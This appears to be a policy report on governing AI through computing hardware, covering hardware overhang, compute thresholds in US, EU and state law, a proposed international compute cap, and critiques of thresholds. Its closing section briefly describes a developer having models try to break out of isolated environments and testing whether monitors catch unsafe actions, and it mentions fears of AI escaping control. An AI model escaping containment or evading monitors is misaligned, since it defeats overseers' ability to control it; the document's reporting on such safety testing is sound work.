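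On METR's trend, the horizon would grow 77-fold during the 1.9 years of lead time, from 27 hours to about 2,000, or a year of full-time work. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, as they did between 2019 and 2025, they would reach about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Even a government with precise notice of a training run nearly two years ahead would therefore not know whether to expect a model that could handle six-week projects or year-long ones.

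By speeding up research, AI may also be reducing the size of machine needed to reach a given level of ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If research on training methods doubled its pace, efficiency would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and next year a machine a ninth the size could match this year's result. The evidence is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

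For dating a particular ability, then, the recent trend in abilities is a better guide than the size of the largest machine.

### Two forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of machine speed are easier to test than forecasts of ability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the fastest machine on the June 2030 TOP500 list is near 50 exaflop/s. LineShine leads the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflop/s. If the top score grows 1.45-fold a year, the long-run rate that Pilz and colleagues used, it will be about 8 exaflop/s in June 2030. Even 1.75-fold growth, the average over the list's first thirty years, would bring it to only 16. To reach 50, the top score would have to grow 2.4-fold a year, close to the pace of the leading AI machines.

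That could happen if an AI company entered a very large site, but newer AI chips are poor at the 64-bit arithmetic that the benchmark requires. A score of 50 exaflop/s would take about 1.9 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, assuming they reached 66% of their peak. It could also happen if the organizers changed the rules to let machines emulate 64-bit arithmetic with low-precision operations. A site the size of Colossus 2 built from B300 chips might then score about 50 exaflop/s. Without one of these changes, the Metaculus forecast looks much too high. Even if it proved correct, we would learn little about AI from it, because a rule change alone could make it come true.

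Pilz and colleagues projected that if trends continued, the leading AI machine of 2030 would reach 2×10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table compares Colossus 2 with the value expected for December 2026 if growth were steady from Colossus to the 2030 figure.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Projected path, December 2026 | Colossus 2, late 2026 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
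| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 200,000 | 900,000 | 1,475,000 | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 425,000 | about 590,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $21 billion | about $32 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 910 MW | 1,246 MW, without cooling | 9,000 MW |

Colossus 2 is ahead of the projected path on every measure. Capacity would now have to grow 2.1-fold a year to reach 20 million by mid-2030, which is well below the recent rate. Power is probably the hardest part of the projection to meet, since no site yet draws even a fifth of the projected 9 gigawatts.

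The next two years will be a good test of the 2030 projection, because most of the candidate sites are already under construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If no site has reached about 2.3 million by January 2028, growth will be behind the 2030 projection.

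### Hardware overhang

Warning from construction fails if the necessary machines already exist. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for several versions of this situation.

In the older sense of "hardware overhang", the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has the software, so the first such system can immediately run as a huge number of copies. Modern training makes this almost unavoidable, because the machine that trains a model can also run many copies of it. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, Colossus could generate about 400 million tokens a second with a 100-billion-parameter model, enough for 40 million copies each writing ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as people speak. Limits on memory speed would reduce the number of copies, but probably not below the millions.

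Others apply the term to training, where an overhang means that a developer could immediately train a much larger model with hardware or money it already has. The tenfold margin between machines and training runs is an example. If a method suddenly made larger runs worthwhile, developers would use that margin to train larger models within months.

The term also appears in arguments about pausing AI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that building advanced AI sooner would leave less of a compute overhang, making progress more gradual. On this view, chips would accumulate during a pause, and the first training run afterward would be a large jump. If the largest machine kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year pause, it would be 11 times as large by the end. If research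 on methods also continued to triple efficiency each year, the first run after the pause could have the effect of one nearly 100 times as large as the last run before it. No one would have built the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still small.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the machines grow this fast because investors expect better models, and that without that prospect they would buy fewer chips. If the machines grew 1.5-fold a year, they would grow only 2.3-fold over two years. Supporters can also argue that a jump after the pause would mostly return developers to where they would have been without it, so no dangerous ability would arrive earlier than it would have anyway. And developers can't always use extra hardware immediately. A much larger model may need months of experiments before its size improves the results, as with GPT-4.5.

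The size of the overhang created by a pause would depend mainly on demand for existing models. About half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 went to serving users. If a pause stopped training but let companies keep selling their models, they would still have a reason to build computing capacity to serve users, and most of the chips used for that can also train models. Construction would probably continue at a slower pace, so some overhang is likely, but a hundredfold jump is unlikely. A pause that also covered construction would avoid most of the overhang.

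### Indicators to watch

Each indicator below gives a different amount of notice. The lead times assume that current trends continue, and the last column describes evidence that would show an indicator doesn't work.

| Indicator | Lead time | What it misses | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and land clearing | 1 to 3.6 years before full operation | Delays, the type of chip, sites without public permits | A record-size site opens that no tracker had listed |
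| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Usually months before full operation | Who uses the chips, buildings without visible fans | Published chip counts repeatedly differ from the estimates by more than a factor of 1.4 |
| Capacity of the largest site, as a limit on training runs | 0 to 1.9 years before a run fills it | Shared use, linked sites, secret runs | A developer trains a record model that no single site could have trained in nine months |
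| Training compute, as a guide to ability | Weeks to months if developers report it before training, otherwise none | Better methods, reinforcement learning, distillation | Models trained by the same method with ten times the compute turn out no better |
| Trend in METR's time horizons | Months, by extrapolation | Untidy real work, unreleased models | New models fall far off the trend, or longer horizons bring no gain in real projects |
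| Speed of the TOP500 leader | None for AI | Nearly all of the largest AI sites | Its use as a warning has already failed, since Colossus 2 was built without affecting the list |

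## The case for overseeing AI through its largest machines

Supporters of oversight through hardware mostly argue that computing hardware is the part of AI development that a government can most easily find, measure and withhold. This argument does not depend on predicting when a particular ability will arrive, for which the size of the largest machine is a poor guide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its 19 authors, five of them then at OpenAI, describe what governments could do with hardware but disagree about which of these steps governments should take.

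### Four properties of computing hardware

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power (compute), the other things a developer needs, and the finished model on four properties that make something easier to govern.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
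| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability means that outsiders can find the hardware. A 2024 paper described machines that drew up to dozens of megawatts. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 now draws about 1,246 megawatts, so the largest machines have become harder to hide. The paper acknowledges that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models run there.

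Excludability means that whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. A chip can do only one job at a time, and its owner can disconnect a customer or a hacker. Published algorithms lack this property because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Its current restrictions on chip exports have worked better, though they seem to have set back China's supercomputers more than its AI models.

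Hardware is quantifiable because a regulator can count the chips and multiply by the speed of each. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. But a chip's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which caused trouble when the US government tried to write a number into a rule.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center graphics chips when the paper was written. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore affect nearly every advanced chip. New suppliers can't replace them quickly, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

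Chip design has become less concentrated since 2024 because Google and Amazon now fill large sites with their own chips, but TSMC manufactures those too. China's chip industry is a greater threat to the concentration of the supply chain. If Huawei can supply many sites like Horinger, controls on TSMC and ASML will matter less.

### Seeing, steering and stopping

These properties could help a government to see what developers are doing, to steer AI development, and to stop developers from breaking the rules.

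A government could require cloud companies to identify large customers and report how much compute each one uses. The companies already have this information because they bill by the chip-hour. Governments could also keep an international registry of advanced chips, in which manufacturers and resellers record every transfer. Inspectors might be able to tell whether a site is training a model or serving users without reading its data, because serving users requires constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site.

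Sastry and colleagues argue that such openness could also ease rivalry between countries. During the Cold War, American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and the supposed missile gap created pressure to build more. Large data centers with unknown purposes could create similar pressure.

Steering means changing who gets compute and what they use it for. Governments already do this when they buy machines for university researchers. They could also prioritize medicine or defenses against cyberattacks, slow AI progress overall, or pool their machines in a joint project.

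Ideas for stopping a training run are less developed. They include chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, chips that a regulator can disable remotely, and controls that let a risky run start only when several parties agree. A simpler measure would be to order a data center's owner to cut off a developer who breaks the law.

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only how people use finished models, as governments do with most products, would not prevent the worst harms. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so criminals who steal a model, or download an open-weight one, can use it without regulators noticing. Even a single small use can do great damage, for example if a model helps somebody design a pathogen. Training still needs a large machine, so it gives regulators a chance to act before copies spread.

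This part of the argument holds up well for the most capable new models but is weaker for abilities that are a few years old, because better methods and distillation make them achievable on much smaller machines.

### A threshold as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the more modest claim that training compute should determine which models a regulator examines, but generally not which safety measures a developer must take.

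They describe training compute as "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide, but they cost more and can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can estimate training compute before the run begins, because they have to budget for the chips.

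Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute, which is easy to measure, to trigger duties that are easy to meet. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine what else the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler also allow some precautions at the threshold itself, such as strong security for the model's parameters, provided that the developer can relax them once tests show that the model is safe enough.

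Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before assessing the ecological risk more fully. The European Union imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without first having to show that a platform is harmful.

A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. It also spares most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26.

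Their advice to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They gave it because later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and never more than about 14% in the cases they considered most relevant. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so a regulator who ignored it could miss much of the compute used to train a leading model.

### Machines or models

A threshold on machines covers anyone who owns enough computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, whatever they use it for. A threshold can instead apply to models, in which case it covers any developer who puts enough total computation, measured in FLOP, into one model, whatever machines they use.

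A supercomputer exists before the models trained on it, and outsiders can check its owner's report against chip sales, power use and satellite images. Training compute is much harder to verify, because a regulator has to trust the developer's figure or compare it with a cloud company's records. But rules for models apply to the company that decides about training and safety, and that company often doesn't own the machine. Anthropic, for example, uses sites that belong to Amazon and SpaceXAI.

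By Anthropic's own account, a model threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models it released in 2026, but a machine threshold could still cover the sites where it trains its models.

### The US order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used both triggers. It required developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including how they protected it and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

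The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large "computing cluster" to report its location and total computing power. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were together in a single data center;
- a network faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them;
- it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The networking condition excluded buildings full of servers that could not work closely together on one model. It also excluded volunteers connected over the internet, because 100 gigabits a second is about 1,700 times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

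The order combined the two triggers for cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which these companies would report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own definition, such a model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

The department sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. In September, it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days.

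The proposal narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second, but it also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. A company that linked several campuses with fast enough cables might therefore have had to report them as one cluster.

The reporting burden would have been small. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, the work of two or three full-time employees.

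The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal that the department had not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order the rule was based on (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

### What 10^20 operations per second meant

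An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the threshold corresponds to:

**10^20 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100 chips**

But the order did not specify a precision. At 8 bits the same chips are twice as fast, so about 50,500 would reach the threshold. Nvidia's advertised speeds with sparsity are twice as high again, which would reduce the number to about 25,300. The proposed rule excluded sparsity but didn't specify a precision either, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

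The table compares several machines with the threshold at 16 bits. For the 2026 sites, it assumes that the chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

| Machine | 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 11 | 0.1 |
| El Capitan | 44 | 0.4 |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 99 | 1.0 |
| Colossus, February 2025 | 198 | 2.0 |
| Prometheus, late 2026 | 760 | 7.6 |
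| Stargate Abilene, late 2026 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,460 | 15 |

El Capitan would fall below the rule's threshold even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled its speed. The rule would therefore have left out the leading American scientific supercomputer while covering the largest company-owned AI machines. That was the right result for a rule about AI training.

Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus to early September 2024. Their combined computing capacity at 16-bit precision was about 1% below the order's threshold, too close to tell whether the site had crossed it. At 8-bit precision, it was twice the threshold. The site doubled in size in mid-February 2025, four weeks after the order ended. Grok-3, the first model with a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, came out the same month. The order ended just as the first machine and the first model were clearly passing its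 thresholds, so nobody found out how useful the reports would have been.

The thresholds for machines and models are well matched. At 40% utilization, a 10^20 FLOP/s machine completes about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day and could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 29 days. A machine a tenth as fast would need about nine and a half months, which is near the longest training run worth doing. The owner of a machine between those two speeds could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model without reporting the machine, but the rule for models would still have applied.

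Many more sites would meet the 2023 threshold today. Epoch AI's data show eight owners with roughly 20 American sites above that level, 101,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of May 2026. To cover only the largest site, the threshold would have to rise about 3.3-fold a year. But even if it were never updated, it would apply to only a handful of very rich companies, so the number of sites alone is not a strong reason to raise it.

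### Thresholds for models

The laws that have taken the order's place set requirements according to the model a developer trains. The oldest, the European Union's AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

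Heim and Koessler think the act mostly uses compute as it should be used, as a first filter. The threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its impact. Under the act's preamble, the count includes computation from every stage that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so it accounts for reinforcement learning better than a count of pretraining alone would.

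Since the federal order ended, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law takes revenue into account too, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

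| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | At least 33 by mid-2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Three with public estimates |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Three with public estimates |
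| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | None with a public estimate while it was in force |

These counts are uncertain and out of date. Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and found 22 others that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. The three above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4.

The numbers have probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. For 2030, its central projection was 235, with a range of 61 to 528. Epoch AI counted each large training run once, even if the developer built several products on it, and assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that the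 true number for the start of 2027 is nearer the low end.

A regulator can probably examine 30 models a year closely, but not 235. To keep the first filter useful, the regulator has to raise the threshold or add a second filter, such as revenue or test results. But Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold.

Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a federal one. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would block state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3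 years*). A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

China may also use compute to decide which systems need more scrutiny. Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of a Chinese AI law from 2024 that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", a category with stricter safety and security requirements.

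### An international cap

All these laws let developers train models of any size if they meet certain requirements. Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want governments to ban the largest training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

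The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would try to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

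The plan has three limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Medium training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Groups of chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. But nobody could have trained DeepSeek-V3 or Apertus, the public Swiss model, under it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 FLOP costs only about $700,000, which many universities could afford. A cap this low gives up one of the main advantages of compute thresholds, which is that they affect only a few rich companies.

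Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They also expect better methods to make models trained within any given limit more capable, so their plan would restrict research on more efficient training as well, which is probably harder to police than the chips.

The limit of 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is less than 1/6,000 of the threshold for clusters in the 2023 order. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, a group of that size could complete 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10^24, so the limit would stop a single hidden group from training a prohibited model in a useful time. Seven such groups working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine months, ignoring losses from slow connections, so the coalition would still have to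 look for scattered chips.

To begin verification, governments would locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power-use monitoring, whistleblower tips, and inspections on demand. They would then track new chips from the few factories that make them and bring large groups of chips into monitored sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking and allow a wider range of uses.

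The four properties of hardware make this plan conceivable. A ban on ideas alone would be almost impossible to verify, but advanced chips are easier to monitor because they are expensive, specialized and made in few places. The United States and China would each collect their own evidence, because neither would rely on the other's word. Under the plan, countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

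Heim and Koessler would let test results override a compute threshold, whereas MIRI's plan would prohibit a training run because of its size alone. They disagree mostly about whether testing a finished model comes too late. If a regulator can safely test a model before anybody uses it, a ban based on a measure as crude as compute forbids many harmless models for little benefit. But if a model could become uncontrollable before tests reveal the danger, the size of the training run is one of the few things a government can check in time.

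Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist. They also accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

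## The case against machine size as the trigger, and the alternatives

Rules triggered by a large machine or training run treat heavy computation as a sign of danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and predicted that fixed thresholds would probably fail. At the time, Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that trains language models, so she knew the subject well and her employer had an interest in the outcome.

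### Why a fixed number ages badly

Small models were already catching up with large ones when Hooker wrote. On a public leaderboard, the best average score of any model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Hooker credits better data and methods such as fine-tuning and distillation, which add little to the training compute count. Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a developer can put a lot of compute into a small model by training it on more text.

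The count also doesn't measure safety work. If two developers use the same compute and only one trains its model to refuse harmful requests, the threshold still applies equally to both models.

Hooker's practical example is the 2023 US executive order, which set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B, for example, can work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

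Legislators also have to define what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the questions this raises. If a run fails and the developer repeats part of it, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count? If a model covered by the law invents a more efficient design, is a smaller model built on that design also covered? Legislators could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

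Heim and Koessler agree that a threshold is not enough by itself. They think regulators can update it and combine it with other measures, such as capability tests or a model's number of users. They also see promise in thresholds based on effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, but the right adjustment is hard to choose. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP set three years ago should now be 3.7×10^24 FLOP if efficiency has tripled each year, or 10^23 FLOP if it has improved tenfold each year, and researchers consider both rates plausible.

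Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with test results, then examine the top 5–10%. The European Union similarly sets its poverty-risk line at 60% of median income, so that the line rises with wages. But a developer couldn't know its model's rank until other companies had released theirs, whereas it can calculate its training compute before a run. A fixed share could also include harmless models in one year and leave out dangerous ones in another.

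Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a simpler defense, that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That was a fair description up to GPT-4 but has become less accurate since. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. These developments support Hooker's view on this point, at least for thresholds as high as California's.

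### One model with little and much inference

A regulator can lower a threshold to allow for better training methods, but training compute doesn't include the work that a finished model does for its users. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for combining the two. It uses orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference**

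The 0.7 figure is within the range of 0.5 to 1 found in earlier studies. The table uses the example of a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP to train. It compares an ordinary answer with one that uses 10,000 times as much computation, for instance by making 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and selecting the best.

| | Ordinary answer | Answer with 10,000 times the inference |
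|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Compute for the answer (FLOP) | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Time on one H100 at 40% utilization | 0.25 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | about 0.01 cents | $1.40 |
| Performs like a model trained with | 10^24 FLOP | about 6×10^26 FLOP |
| Training compute under a legal threshold | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

For the second answer, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The two ends of the range give 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. So a model trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's rules might match one trained with well over California's threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training with 6×10^26 FLOP would cost about $440 million. The small model would cost about $700,000 to train, and a thousand difficult answers would add $1,400, or several times that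 if slow memory limits the chips' speed.

Extra inference doesn't always help this much. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau, and that getting past it takes research. The gains are also largest on problems with checkable answers. But developers have been raising the plateaus. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. Even o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, outperformed many leading models at programming.

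According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold creates a duty that depends on inference. Ord considers two fixes. One is to count inference toward the threshold, but a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it. The other is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but regulators would then have to decide which training qualifies. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding separate controls on models in use.

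Heavy inference also strengthens the case for oversight through hardware. A thief who ran the example model on a server with eight H100s could get 2.7 million ordinary answers a day, but only about 270 difficult ones. If a dangerous ability depends on long reasoning, stolen and open-weight models are less useful to people with few chips. But the chips don't have to be in one place, so a regulator would learn more from a customer's total rented capacity than from the size of the largest site.

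Developers can use inference during training too. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other, searching through possible moves before each turn, which made them stronger but slower. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search directly, and repeated the process with the improved model. If developers can improve language models in the same way, much of the compute will go into producing training examples. The EU's threshold includes this compute, but a threshold based only on the final training run would exclude most of it.

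### What a large site is doing

A large site may not be used to train a leading model. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. LineShine, the leader of the TOP500, is a machine for physics simulation. A site's owner may also not be its user. For example, Anthropic rents all of the first Colossus from a competitor.

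A dangerous run can also use just a small part of a site's computing capacity. Meta's Prometheus has about 770,000 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, a tenth of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 19 days. The rest could serve advertisements in the meantime, and the site would look the same from outside as it would without the run.

Defenders of hardware oversight reply that cloud companies can report what outsiders can't see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes data center usage reports among the next steps for compute-based regulation. Such reports would cover much of the leading companies' work because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity.

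A provider can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer could have done. For example, a customer that rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days could complete about 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Network traffic can also help the provider tell whether the customer is training a model or serving users.

But without looking at the customer's code or data, the provider can't tell whether those 72 million chip-hours went into one model or a hundred experiments. It also doesn't know what the model can do. Traffic is becoming a weaker clue, because a model generates large amounts of text during reinforcement learning, much as it does when serving users. A customer that splits a project between two providers looks half as large to each, so somebody has to combine their reports. If the customer buys through a reseller, the provider may not know who the final customer is.

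Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run many of their own models on their own machines. In those cases, the provider would be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need audits or inspections to check the figures.

### What oversight costs

A threshold that stays fixed covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give the few qualified regulators too much to oversee and burden companies far from the frontier. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits more easily than startups can, so the rules could help the leading companies stay ahead. A high threshold avoids most of this burden, as the one in the 2023 order would have.

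Hooker points out that a multilingual model divides its capacity among its languages, so it needs more compute to match a single-language model in each one. A single compute threshold therefore puts a greater burden on developers who try to serve speakers of smaller languages.

Smaller countries would also have reason to worry about who runs an international system. Belfield explores an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar division for AI would leave most countries dependent on a few others for access to the best models. Within a country, a government that can order cloud companies to cut off a dangerous developer could use the same power against a critic or a political opponent's business.

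Usage reports can expose customers' plans. A competitor who learned that a company had reserved 100,000 more chips for two months could guess that a new model was coming. If inspectors also read the data on the chips, they might see medical records or trade secrets. Limiting reports to the identity of very large customers and their chip-hours would reduce these risks, but regulators would then miss whatever the cloud companies miss.

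Oversight can also lead owners to hide their machines, as fear of American sanctions may have done with supercomputers in China. Owners who expect a report to lead to restrictions have a reason to conceal a site, split it into smaller ones or build it in another country. Regulators are more likely to get honest reports if reporting alone doesn't put the owner at a disadvantage.

### Models in use before release

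According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of advanced models on criteria it hasn't specified. Blocking a release comes late, because the developer has already trained the model and its employees may have used it for months. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that secretly uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The company might never release that model.

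OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that arose before a model's release. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, found kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests, closer monitoring and more user control. A rule tied to public release would not have covered this internal use.

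OpenAI now has controls at several earlier points. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, distinguishes the stages of research, employee use and release to outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further tests and examines alerts from internal use.

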